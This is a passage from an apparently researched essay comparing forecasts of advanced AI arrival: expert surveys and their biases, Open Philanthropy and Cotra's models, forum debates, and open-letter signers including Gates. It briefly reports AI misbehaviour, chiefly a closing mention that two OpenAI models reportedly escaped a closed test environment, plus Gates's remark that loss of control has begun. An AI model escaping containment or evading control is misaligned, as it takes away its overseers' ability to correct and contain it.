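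AI Impacts took several steps to limit this. Its invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". In 2023 it offered $50 to one small group and nothing to another, found that the money raised the response rate substantially, and then paid everyone. In 2022 it had sent invitations with different logos, including those of MIRI and Oxford, and saw no clear effect on who replied, although Grace says this was not a careful experiment. Of those who began the 2023 survey, 95% finished, so few can have quit out of annoyance at the questions about extinction. In 2022, 73% finished.

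AI Impacts has been accused of wanting to please its funders. It replies that money for such work has been easy to find, and that it spent much of that money on payments meant to reduce this bias.

Its best test used the respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. They are unlikely to have taken part because of a passion for AI safety. Their median probability of extinction or something similar was 5%, the same as for the whole sample, which is good evidence that committed safety researchers did not produce the 5% figure. But this result is about how worried respondents were, so it doesn't show whether people who expect HLMI soon were more likely to reply.

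The most useful check on whether non-response skewed the dates is a comparison of 369 people who answered in 2023 with 589 who didn't, using public information about them. People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who answered. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited, and people in Asia 84% as likely. HLMI forecasts didn't differ significantly by number of citations, so the shortage of highly cited researchers probably doesn't distort the date much. But respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, so a fully representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date than 2047.

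The six venues that AI Impacts used also leave people out. They are mainly for machine learning and general AI, and don't include the main conferences on robotics or computational linguistics. Adding four venues in 2023 changed the HLMI date very little, which suggests that a few more academic venues wouldn't change it much either. A more serious gap is the staff of the leading AI companies, who publish less and less at these venues. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts thinks they are probably under-represented in the 2024 survey. If they share the early dates that the heads of their companies give, the field's forecast looks later than it would if they were fully represented. The 2024 answers were also more than 18 months old when AI Impacts published them.

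Better sampling would not make AI researchers good at forecasting. Grace and colleagues accept this, and write that answers which change so much with the wording are unlikely to be an accurate guide. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought a great deal about when HLMI might arrive. AI Impacts uses that figure to show that enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, but it also means that the date the survey reports is mostly based on the first impressions of people who had not studied the question.

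## What effective altruists expected from 2016 to 2022, and the argument over whether they were outliers

In May 2016 Open Philanthropy was preparing to make AI a priority. Holden Karnofsky, who ran its work on AI risk, distrusted the expert surveys, writing in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that respondents were mostly giving off-the-cuff answers. He estimated at least a 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2036. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would support that figure, and highly confident that it would support at least 1%. He gave no median year, and said he had seen no data or arguments that should make anyone confident about the date.

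Karnofsky's milestone, transformative AI, was easier to reach than the surveys' HLMI. AI would count as transformative if it could do the work of most full-time jobs, unaided and at a similar cost to human workers. It would also count if it could replace human scientists in developing a technology that changed the world as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky thought anything meeting Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI would probably qualify.

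Even so, Karnofsky's 10% was lower than the outside experts' estimate. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the most-cited researchers' median answers imply about a 28% chance of HLMI by 2036, if the probability is spread evenly between the years they gave. Karnofsky wrote "at least 10%", so he may have privately expected more, but the published figure was not extreme.

He thought that survey was the most useful one available, but he gave more weight to long conversations with three AI researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. All three were close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He acknowledged that they were early in their careers and not a representative sample. His forecast was compatible with the outside experts' answers, but he based it largely on the views of people in or near EA.

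Open Philanthropy repeated the 10% figure in a later note and called its view "very contentious". The note was about a change as large as the industrial revolution, and many people who expect capable machines do not expect them to have such a large effect. The date alone hardly explains why the view was contentious, since the surveyed experts gave earlier dates.

### Earlier dates at Oxford in 2017

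Some researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) expected AGI much sooner. In 2017 Toby Ord asked well-known staff there, though not Bostrom, to draw their cumulative probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. He published the results only in December 2025, in a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. The eight median years were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079, with 2034 in the middle.

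AI researchers in the 2016 ESPAI survey had given 2061 for HLMI, 27 years later than the group in Ord's exercise. Ord didn't say how the exercise defined AGI, and the group had only eight people, but a difference in definitions is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The group's earlier date is also a large change from 2014, when Muehlhauser wrote that he and Bostrom expected HLMI later than AI scientists did.

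William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, remembers 2017 as the year of a "Great AI Timelines Scare". DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero had alarmed people, and a couple of leading safety researchers were arguing that AGI might be five years away. MacAskill recalls that many others, including close advisers to Open Philanthropy's staff, expected it in 10 to 20 years. He did not believe those forecasts, and now thinks he was wrong.

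Another participant in the 2025 discussion recalls a confidential talk in 2018, given by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but feared that saying so publicly would convince others that AI was important without convincing them that it was dangerous. If this memory is accurate, the published forecasts make EA's timelines look longer than they were.

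### Cotra's report and how it reached 2050

The best-known EA forecast came from a long draft report, usually called "biological anchors", that Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, circulated in September 2020. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system with the methods of 2020. Nobody knew the figure, so she made six estimates, most of them based on comparisons with biology. The lowest, about 10<sup>28</sup> operations, started from the computation a human brain performs while a person grows up. The highest, about 10<sup>41</sup>, started from all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She weighted the six estimates and assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three and a half years, up to a limit. Then she estimated how much computation a project could afford as chips became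 cheaper and budgets grew. The model's forecast for a given year is the probability that a project could afford the computation required in that year.

That probability reached 10% in 2032, 50% in about 2053 and 78% in 2100. Cotra's overall view at the time, which also allowed for considerations outside the model, was similar, with a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

The highest and lowest comparisons differ by a factor of ten trillion, so the date depends heavily on the weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who admired the report, replaced each number in Cotra's spreadsheet with one he found more plausible. He recalls in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that this gave a median of about 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked why, if the same method could give 2030 or 2050, people didn't admit that the intuition came first. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model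 had changed his intuitions, though he accepted that people tend to fit models to what they already believe.

Cotra also used a demanding definition of transformative AI, which would have to speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year, if people used it wherever it was profitable. If that is harder to achieve than HLMI, her forecast of 2050 differed from the AI researchers' 2061 by more than the 11-year gap suggests.

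### Karnofsky's numbers in 2021 and Cotra's in 2022

Karnofsky agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of Cotra's report, which treats computing power as the only serious obstacle. He thought it almost certain that people would not build transformative AI in the way she had modelled. Karnofsky (2021), in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, still used the report to judge which forecasts were reasonable. He gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100.

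He also said how far someone's probability of transformative AI could differ from his before he would struggle to understand their reasons. The range was 25% to 75% for 2060 and 10% to 50% for 2036. The 2036 range was wide enough to include both a sceptic and someone who thought transformative AI was as likely as not within 15 years.

His forecast for 2060 was deliberately cautious. By then, on Cotra's estimates, a company could afford the largest training runs anyone could imagine needing, and researchers would have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He would therefore be "mildly surprised" if transformative AI had not arrived. He would usually translate that into a 60% or 65% probability that it would arrive by 2060, but he lowered the figure to 50% because he thought the burden of proof was on people making such a claim.

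Kokotajlo replied that he would be mildly surprised if AI had not brought the world to a point of no return by 2036. He saw several routes to it, such as larger models or a new method, and thought a sceptic had to believe that all of them would fail. Karnofsky answered that someone could also have listed several routes in 1970 or 1990. OpenAI's large language model GPT-3 had been available for over a year, and nobody seemed to have made it do economically useful work in a very human-like way.

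In March 2022 Karnofsky explained his position in an email to the economist Tyler Cowen, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022). He compared himself to climate scientists, whose broad departures from conventional wisdom deserve attention even when the details of their debates are hard to follow. He wrote that the different ways of running Cotra's analysis all pointed to transformative AI this century, as did the expert surveys, a line that Cold Takes' *Replies to Ancient Tweets* quotes in full. So he thought AI researchers shared his view even though it differed from ordinary opinion.

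Cotra shortened her timeline in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She now gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 35% by 2036, 50% by about 2040 and 60% by 2050. She had previously assumed that a transformative system would need to do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. Her forecast changed mainly because she came to think that automating most of the work of AI research would be enough, since the resulting systems would soon produce others that could do the rest. She also thought AI could learn to write code and run experiments from short tasks, which need much less computation to train on.

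Some readers found the new numbers odd because they implied that, if transformative AI had not arrived by 2040, it would have only a 20% chance of arriving in the next ten years. Cotra replied that companies were increasing their spending on training from a low level and could not keep up that rate for ever. Once spending growth slowed, each further year would add less to the probability.

| Forecast | Made in | Chance by 2036 | Year with a 50% chance |
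|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky, transformative AI | 2016 | at least 10% | not given |
| AI researchers (ESPAI), HLMI | 2016 | – | 2061 |
| Eight FHI staff, AGI | 2017 | – | 2034 |
| Cotra, transformative AI | 2020 | 15% | about 2050 |
| Karnofsky, transformative AI | 2021 | at least 10% | about 2060 |
| AI researchers (ESPAI), HLMI | 2022 | – | 2060 |
| Cotra, transformative AI | 2022 | 35% | about 2040 |

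Karnofsky and the AI researchers gave almost the same year for a 50% chance of advanced AI. Cotra's estimate was about ten years earlier than the researchers' in 2020 and 20 years earlier in 2022, but the researchers moved most of the way towards hers in 2023. Unlike Karnofsky and Cotra, the FHI staff were clear outliers.

### LessWrong and Yudkowsky

Shorter timelines were common on LessWrong, an online forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and overlaps with EA. One collection of its users' most popular forecasts had a median of 25 years until AGI, compared with about 40 for Karnofsky. That was only five years shorter than the 30 Cotra gave in 2020.

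Some individuals went much further. In a comment on the "fire alarm" post of April 2022, a machine learning researcher described how their expected wait had shrunk. Around 2007 it was 60 to 90 years, based on how long it might take to copy a human brain in software. DeepMind's AlphaGo reduced it to 40 to 60 years, and the language model GPT-2 to 15 to 30. By 2022 they gave an 80% probability to a wait of 2 to 15 years.

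Yudkowsky avoided naming a year, but in December 2021 he conceded that his behaviour seemed to reveal "a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050". In 2017 he had bet the economist Bryan Caplan, at even odds, that AI would kill everyone by January 2030, though he said at the time that the bet was not very serious. His institute, MIRI, wrote in 2017 that its researchers had no consensus, and that together they gave a medium to high probability that AGI would not exist by 2035.

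### The exchange of April 2022

The argument about famous names took place under *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). Google had just announced PaLM, a large language model, and the post's author thought there was a better than 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous in three to seven years. The ESPAI survey that summer gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2029, the last of those years. The author wanted EA's leaders to start a campaign among AI experts, and wondered whether Karnofsky was the person to convince.

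Aidan O'Gara, a commenter, disagreed that AGI had even a 10% chance of arriving within ten years. O'Gara wrote that PaLM suggested faster progress in language but might not lead to success in the many fields where data are scarce. O'Gara found Karnofsky's timeline reasonable, if slightly too short, and added that they had never met anyone outside EA who seriously believed superintelligent systems could take over the world within decades.

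Evan Murphy replied that many prominent people outside EA had warned about advanced AI, and named Hawking, Musk, Gates, the writer and podcaster Sam Harris and everyone who signed the 2015 open letter. Murphy agreed that strikingly few people were really concerned, but thought these examples showed that the idea was not limited to effective altruists and the companies building AGI.

O'Gara then gave a much fuller answer. The letter mentions no timelines, and its signers agreed only that the dangers were significant and the research important. Gates's remark about Kurzweil implied a long wait. O'Gara also divided the people with short or medium timelines into three clusters:

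- AI researchers, who gave HLMI a 50% chance by about 2060.
- The "EA AI Safety establishment", including decision makers at Open Philanthropy, FHI, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose timelines O'Gara thought were similar to the researchers'.
- Yudkowsky, MIRI and many LessWrong users, who expected AGI much sooner.

Murphy conceded to O'Gara that Gates and some of the others were not on record with particularly short timelines. But Murphy questioned the surveys, because most were several years old and some asked when machines would do 99% or 100% of human tasks. Automating a few activities, Murphy argued, might be enough to transform the world.

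Another reader pointed out that the first ESPAI survey came before the first GPT model, and expected a new survey to give earlier dates. When the new survey came out a few months later, its dates had moved by only a year or two, which a commenter acknowledged in the same discussion.

### The argument in premises

O'Gara's first comment contains a short argument, with its second premise left unstated:

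1. Informed people outside EA do not seriously believe that superintelligent AI could take over the world within decades.
2. If informed outsiders don't share a group's belief, the group has some reason to doubt it.
3. So effective altruists have some reason to doubt that a takeover could happen within decades.

Murphy's reply attacks the first premise. To work as a reply about timing, it needs a third step that Murphy never stated:

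1. Hawking, Musk, Gates, Harris and the signers of the letter warned about advanced AI.
2. They are outside EA.
3. People who warn about advanced AI expect it within decades.
4. So people outside EA also expect advanced AI within decades.

O'Gara showed that the third step is false. Gates is a clear counterexample, and nothing in the letter suggests that its signers had early dates. The second step is also weaker than it looks, because Hawking and Musk advised a safety institute and a few of the signers worked at FHI or MIRI. Musk's private warning in 2014 did include an early date and could have helped Murphy's case, but neither Murphy nor O'Gara mentioned it.

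Murphy did show that Hawking, who was outside EA, had taken an AI takeover seriously. O'Gara had said that nobody they knew outside EA did, but accepted that personal acquaintances were "absolutely not the best reference class".

O'Gara supplied the best evidence against the first premise. If AI researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060, then plenty of informed outsiders expected very advanced AI within four decades. The premise holds only as a claim about how likely a takeover is, because the median researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI at just 5%. On that reading, effective altruists and outsiders disagreed more about how dangerous advanced AI would be than about when it would arrive.

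O'Gara's three clusters are a better guide than either list of premises, but the middle cluster was less uniform than it seemed. O'Gara places FHI there, but its staff were among those with the shortest timelines in Ord's 2017 exercise. Within months, Cotra's timelines no longer fit the middle cluster either. In *AI Timelines*, a later discussion among three people who had each spent hundreds of hours on the question, the median estimate of the time until AI could automate 99% of remote jobs was four years for Kokotajlo, 13 for Cotra and 40 for Ege Erdil of the research group Epoch.

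### Yudkowsky's charge that the dates were too late

In December 2025, Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy and the Oxford effective altruists of expecting AGI too late and underestimating the danger. He thought these beliefs had controlled EA's funding, and that Open Philanthropy had promoted them at the expense of saner ones. His main example was Cotra's median forecast of 30 years. He asked insiders for evidence that people with shorter timelines had controlled substantial amounts of money before ChatGPT.

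He wrote that Karnofsky's estimate of a 10% chance by 2036 did not count in the funder's favour. He compared it to an announcement by a passenger in an expensive suit on a sinking ship, who interrupts the rush to the lifeboats to say there is a 10% chance of the ship sinking as early as next week.

Karnofsky replied in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that the 2021 numbers were the best public record of what he had believed for several years. He now put the chance of AGI by about 2031 above 50%, and accepted that his old timeline might count as bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he defended the decisions, saying that a 10% to 50% chance by 2036 had seemed "plenty to motivate urgent action". Between 2016 and 2022 he had spent much time on what to fund if only ten, five or three years remained. He thought that deferring to the people with the shortest timelines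 would often have been worse, because many of them wanted less work on policy.

A researcher who had worked at Stuart Russell's centre in Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy funded, conceded more. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, the researcher agreed that "~30 year median timelines" was a fair summary of the funder's view around 2020. But they thought this view had made little difference to technical grants, since people usually prefer to prepare for the cases in which AI comes soon. Open Philanthropy had also tried not to influence its grantees. One of its staff once frustrated the researcher by refusing to share their own views.

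Another participant went further, estimating that most of the funder's AI safety money was aimed at scenarios with shorter timelines or greater danger than Yudkowsky described, and that many staff had median timelines under 30 years. Karnofsky's 2016 post supports part of this, because he wrote that AI would have been a lower priority without at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years.

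There was also a dispute about what the funder had promoted. Cotra wrote in her draft that it was not Open Philanthropy's institutional view and asked people not to share it widely in simplified form, but Karnofsky publicised it on his blog. Cotra's colleague Tom Davidson built a model that gave considerably earlier dates. Open Philanthropy published it two months after ChatGPT's release, which looks convenient, though someone who helped build the model says in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* that the basic version existed by December 2021 and that the rest was checking and revision.

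Much of this evidence comes from the memories of people whose reputations are at stake. Records from the time are better evidence. They support Yudkowsky's claim that the funder's published medians were about 30 years or more, but contradict his claim about Oxford, where Ord's group had a median of 2034. The claim about money is harder to judge, because a funder could make much the same grant to a safety researcher whether it expected AGI in 2035 or 2060.

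Yudkowsky was not persuaded. He thought Open Philanthropy's staff were earnest but had not noticed how much their beliefs depended on what their funders and friends found acceptable. If he was right, social pressure made their timelines longer, whereas critics of EA usually suspect that its members persuade one another to adopt shorter ones.

The funder's forecasts looked bold compared with those of professional forecasters. In a 2020 report, Cotra projected that a single training run would cost $1 billion by 2025. In 2022, superforecasters expected the most expensive run to cost $35 million in 2024, $100 million in 2030 and $300 million in 2050.

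## Warnings since 2023, and what the signers say they believe

O'Gara could show that the 2015 letter contains no timelines because anyone can read it in a minute. Since that exchange in 2022, campaigners have published four more prominent statements about advanced AI. If the signers had said when they expected AGI, a list of their names would be much better evidence about timelines than Murphy's list was.

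| Statement | Organiser | Signatures | Date for advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute (FLI) | more than 30,000 | none |
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | more than 350 | none |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | FLI | 134,015 | none from the signers; a note gives the companies' aim, "in the coming decade" |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | a coalition that includes FLI | hundreds of people and organisations | none |

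The first count comes from the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the second from Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023), and the third from a running total on the institute's website.

### What the signers asked for

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) contains the most specific demand. Its signers called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, but Silicon Valley companies ignored the request. The signers wrote that the labs were in "an out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody could understand, predict or reliably control. The first 1,100 or so signers included Musk, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the heads of two smaller AI companies, Stability AI and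 Conjecture (Fortune, 2023). Yoshua Bengio also signed (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*).

In the letter, the signers called for a six-month pause but made no forecast of when AGI would arrive. Someone who expected AGI in 2100 could have made the same urgent demand, because chatbots were already spreading falsehoods faster than schools and regulators could cope.

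The second statement is a single sentence, printed in full in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Its signers said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, whose companies were building the most advanced systems.

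Like the 2015 letter, this statement does not depend on a particular date, since governments prepare for pandemics without knowing when the next one will come. A researcher who agreed with that autumn's ESPAI results could have signed it.

In October 2025 FLI went further with the *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed again. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also names among the signers Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser. Prince Harry and the rapper will.i.am signed too, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”*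 (2025). After more than 50,000 people had signed, the Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to support an open letter on AI safety.

This is the only one of the four statements that comes with a timeline, which is the companies' own. A note below the statement explains that many leading AI companies say they aim to build superintelligence "in the coming decade", or by about 2035. A signer might believe the companies, or might think they will fail for fifty years and still not want them to try. A ban would also give up very little if superintelligence were a century away. But a person who was sure it was that distant would probably not bother to sign, so a signature is some evidence that the signer takes seriously the possibility of it coming sooner.

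FLI announced the fourth statement on 4 March 2026. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, describes its backers as faith groups, conservative media figures, labour unions, progressive organisations and AI thinkers. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) repeats the demand for a ban on superintelligence as one of its 33 principles. Most of the others concern issues that companies and governments could already act on, such as chatbots that form emotional bonds with children, AI monopolies, and legal responsibility for harm. Someone who believes that superintelligence is science fiction could therefore support nearly all of the declaration.

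Alongside the declaration, the coalition published a poll in which 69% of 1,004 likely American voters wanted superintelligence prohibited until it was proven safe. This answer doesn't show how soon voters expected superintelligence, because even those who thought it would never arrive could want it prohibited.

The signers of these later statements are more varied than those of 2015, and the lists show that the worry has spread far beyond effective altruism. The organisers are no more varied than before, and people close to the AI safety groups still do much of the work of collecting names. FLI was behind two of the four statements and helped with a third. At least 15 of the individuals who endorsed the declaration gave FLI as their affiliation, and the declaration's other endorsers include Effective Altruism Estonia and Malo Bourgon of MIRI.

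### Why people signed the pause letter

Two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, asked some of the signers what they had meant. In the spring of 2023 they wrote to the first hundred signers with public email addresses and to nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions, 21 through interviews and the rest through online forms. Many early signers were experts whom FLI had approached personally before it published the letter.

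*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that almost none of the signers it covers had signed in the hope of getting a six-month pause. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, didn't believe any signer expected one. Several disagreed with much of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates, an AI researcher at Northeastern University, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signer hadn't read the whole letter.

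Some signed the letter because they hoped to get politicians' attention. The robot ethicist Alan Winfield said that a thousand signatures wouldn't make a difference but regulators would. Others were thinking of the companies, which could not easily slow down while their competitors raced ahead. Peter Reiner, who studies the ethics of neuroscience, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious.

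The interviewees worried mostly about the near future, and most of them mentioned job losses. Vardi expected more and better phishing emails, and the computer scientist Benjamin Rosman feared that criminals would clone people's voices to fake kidnappings. Others talked about political manipulation, the power of a few large companies, or the treatment of badly paid workers who label data. Only a few shared the letter's concern with human extinction. One of them, the software researcher James Koppel, argued that nobody should build powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humankind.

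Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training software by rewarding it for good results), had a worry that falls between these two groups. He pointed out that a system will optimise whatever goal its designers specify, and that they can't know the result in advance. Stuart Russell and other safety researchers had long argued that the same problem could lead to disaster. A person can therefore accept a large part of the case for existential risk while worrying mainly about products already on sale.

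Struckman and Kupiec do not report how many people signed because they thought human-level AI was near. The closest question they asked was how far signers agreed, from 1 to 5, that AGI was likely "within a lifetime". Even complete agreement would reveal little about timelines, since someone who expected AGI in 2090 could give the same rating as someone who expected it in 2030.

The interviews contain a few better clues, which suggest that the signers' views differed. Perilli thought that developers saw a once-in-a-lifetime chance to be the person who delivers AGI, which suggests that he took the prospect seriously. Samuel Tenka, a doctoral student at MIT, said that the AI of 2023 was "not anywhere near human cognition" but felt threatened anyway, because in many jobs AI "just needs to be good enough". Vardi said that doomsday "is not upon us", declined to say whether it was coming, and said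 that people should deal with the dangers in front of them.

Will Knight of the magazine Wired, quoted by MIT News, summarized the study by writing that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity". The word "looming" covers both how soon the threat might arrive and how dangerous it is, so his description would fit a signer who thought the threat was real but distant, or one who thought it was close but unlikely to be fatal.

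The study covers only 37 people, roughly one in a thousand of those who eventually signed. About a quarter of the emails received a reply, and MIT is over-represented, so the study can't reliably estimate what percentage of all signers feared extinction. It is much better evidence that a signature can be misleading, because even this small sample included several people who largely disagreed with the letter they had signed.

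Signing such a letter is weak evidence of when a researcher expects AGI, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 30% of AI researchers expect AGI within ten years, and that 60% of them would sign a call for a pause, compared with 40% of their colleagues. Out of 1,000 researchers, 180 who expect AGI within ten years would sign, along with 280 who don't. Learning that a researcher had signed would therefore raise the probability that they expect AGI within ten years from 30% to only 39%.

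The extinction statement is a single sentence about extinction, so people are less likely to have signed it for other reasons. Vardi found something to agree with in the pause letter despite rejecting many of its claims, but the statement offers someone like him no other claim to support. A signature on it is therefore better evidence of worry than a signature on the pause letter, but no better evidence of the signer's timeline.

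### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun share a Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and all three signed the 2015 letter. Of the three, only Hinton and Bengio signed the May 2023 statement on extinction (IT Brew, 2023). Both later signed the call to prohibit superintelligence, and Bengio also endorsed the 2026 declaration.

Their split is a reason not to treat "the experts" as if they all agreed. LeCun signed the mild 2015 letter but declined to sign the later sentence that ranks AI with nuclear war, apparently because it was too strong for him. The 2015 signatures of all three are therefore not evidence that all three fear extinction from AI.

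LeCun's decision not to sign fits his earlier doubts about an AI takeover and about AGI arriving soon. Either doubt would have been enough to keep him from signing, so not signing, like signing, is a poor guide to a person's timeline.

### Gates, from manageable risks to the world's top priority

Gates is the most useful early warner to follow because he has talked about AI often and his position has changed a great deal. His 2013 remark about Kurzweil implied that human-level AI would arrive in 2093 or later.

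In 2022, Bill Gates challenged OpenAI to build a model that could get a top score on a high school biology exam. He expected it to take two or three years, but it took a few months. In March 2023 he wrote that AI's remaining weaknesses, such as in abstract reasoning, would be "largely fixed in less than two years and possibly much faster", according to Fortune (2023). He was predicting an early date for fixing particular weaknesses, not for AGI.

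Gates expected faster progress, but in his July 2023 essay *The risks of AI are real but manageable* he wrote that the future of AI would be "not as grim as some people think or as rosy as others think". He also considered what would happen if a future AI decided that it didn't need humans any more, and answered that people had controlled dangerous inventions before. Instead of banning cars, they had adopted speed limits and safety standards, and the rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, though flawed, had helped prevent a nuclear war.

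In the summer of 2023 Gates expected quick progress, but he also opposed the pause, which was the main demand of the people most worried about that progress. Pringle (2023), in *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons*, quotes him as arguing that criminals would not stop making new tools, and that the effort to stop them should not slow down either.

He gave his next well-known date in February 2025, on a television comedy show. *Bill Gates*, a CNBC article reprinted in The Nightly, begins by reporting that within a decade the world would no longer need humans "for most things". Taken at face value, this is a forecast for about 2035, some 58 years earlier than his 2013 remark implied.

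The quotations in the article support a narrower claim. Gates expected great medical advice and great tutoring to become free and commonplace "over the next decade". He said that making things, moving things and growing food would be solved problems "over time", without giving a number of years. The words "for most things" could refer to either period. Even on the cautious reading, he now expected machines to be doing some of people's most skilled work within ten years, which he almost certainly had not expected in 2013.

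That August he was less definite. He told CNN that AI was improving "at a rate that surprises me" but could not yet do the most complex programming, and that people in the field disagreed about whether that was a year or two away or more like ten (Coacci, 2025, *Bill Gates says AI is moving at a speed that ‘surprises’*). He was still fairly cheerful about jobs, and suggested that higher productivity could allow smaller school classes and longer holidays.

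A year later Gates was no longer cheerful. On 26 August 2026 he published an essay of nearly 6,000 words, and he told the New York Times that dealing with the risks of AI should be "the world's top priority". According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), which carried the interview, he spoke up because AI had improved far more than he expected and because the industry had ignored danger signs that it once said would make it more careful. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had shocked him most. Programming is the subject he knows best, and he said that AI was now "in a meaningful sense better than I am".

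In *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*, the abridged version of Gates's essay, the phrase about the top priority follows questions about how to narrow the gap between rich and poor and how to protect people who lose their livelihoods. Much of the essay is about unemployment, crime, bioweapons and children's development, and it only briefly discusses AI systems that act in ways their designers didn't intend. Quoting Gates as saying that extinction is the world's top priority confuses his essay with a different warning.

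Bill Gates didn't name a year for AGI, but he wrote that smart robots would begin to compete with people at some physical tasks, in construction and hotels for instance, by the end of the decade. In a podcast with GeekWire, he said that robots able to do physical jobs were "only a couple of years" away. "Other than robots, I'd say the bad stuff is imminent," he said, according to Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* (2026).

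He had thought losing control of AI would be a problem "many years from now", but he now believed that it had begun. He told GeekWire that the industry used to name points at which it would stop and think, including easier bioweapons, easier cyberattacks, mass unemployment and loss of control. "We're in the process of crossing every single one of those thresholds," he said.

He had also changed his mind about slowing AI, which he had opposed in 2015 and 2023. He wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI advances around the world, though he didn't expect anyone to produce one.

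Gates was a more independent witness this time than in 2015, when he had just read Bostrom. He mostly attributes his change of mind to using the products himself. But when he explained his fear of losing control, he cited a podcast interview with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. As in 2015, his sense of how fast AI was moving came from his own experience of technology, and part of his worry came from people who study the danger for a living.

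### Musk

The five- and ten-year periods in Musk's private warning of November 2014 ended in late 2019 and late 2024, before FLI asked anyone to sign a call for a ban on superintelligence.

Musk was still worried enough in March 2023 to sign the pause letter. Gates had grown calmer about AI by that spring, but Musk was unimpressed and wrote that Gates's understanding of AI had been limited in their early meetings and "still is". By July, Musk had founded an AI company, xAI.

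Musk's actions don't settle whether he meant what he signed. A person might ask all the companies building AGI to stop, and start a rival when they refuse, either because he expects AGI soon and distrusts them or because he simply wants time to catch up.

In 2026 Gates said that all the AI leaders he knew were privately worried, "which is basically everybody but Elon". This is Gates's impression of Musk, with whom he has quarrelled in public. If it is right, Musk, who warned early and has the shortest timeline, has become the least concerned of them, which would show that a shorter timeline does not always go with greater worry.

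### More urgent demands, but few dates

The demands have become much stronger since 2015. Signers asked for research in the first letter, a six-month pause on larger models in the second, and a ban in the third. None of the four statements since 2023 gives a date when the signers themselves expect advanced AI, so in that respect they are no better as evidence about timelines than the letter Murphy cited.

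Organisers have a good reason to leave dates out, because the broader a coalition is, the less its members are likely to agree about timing. Koppel thought the pause letter was meant to "get as many people on board as possible with some common ground". A sentence predicting superintelligence by 2035 would have driven away signers who expected it in 2060, and probably many who were thinking about their children's chatbots.

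Some individual signers do give dates, and Gates's have moved much closer. In 2015 he said the danger from superintelligence was decades away. In 2026 he described the main dangers as imminent and expected the slowest of them, competition from robots, within the decade. Other signers may not have changed their views as much, and most of his new dates are for unemployment, crime and weapons, dangers that could all arrive well before a machine that can do everything people can.

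The newest warnings also depend less on forecasts, because the people giving them can point to events that have already happened. In 2015 Hawking asked his readers to imagine a machine that its makers could not contain. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the United States government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. They did so after two of OpenAI's models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment (Fortune, 2026).

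## How far apart the groups are in 2024 to 2026

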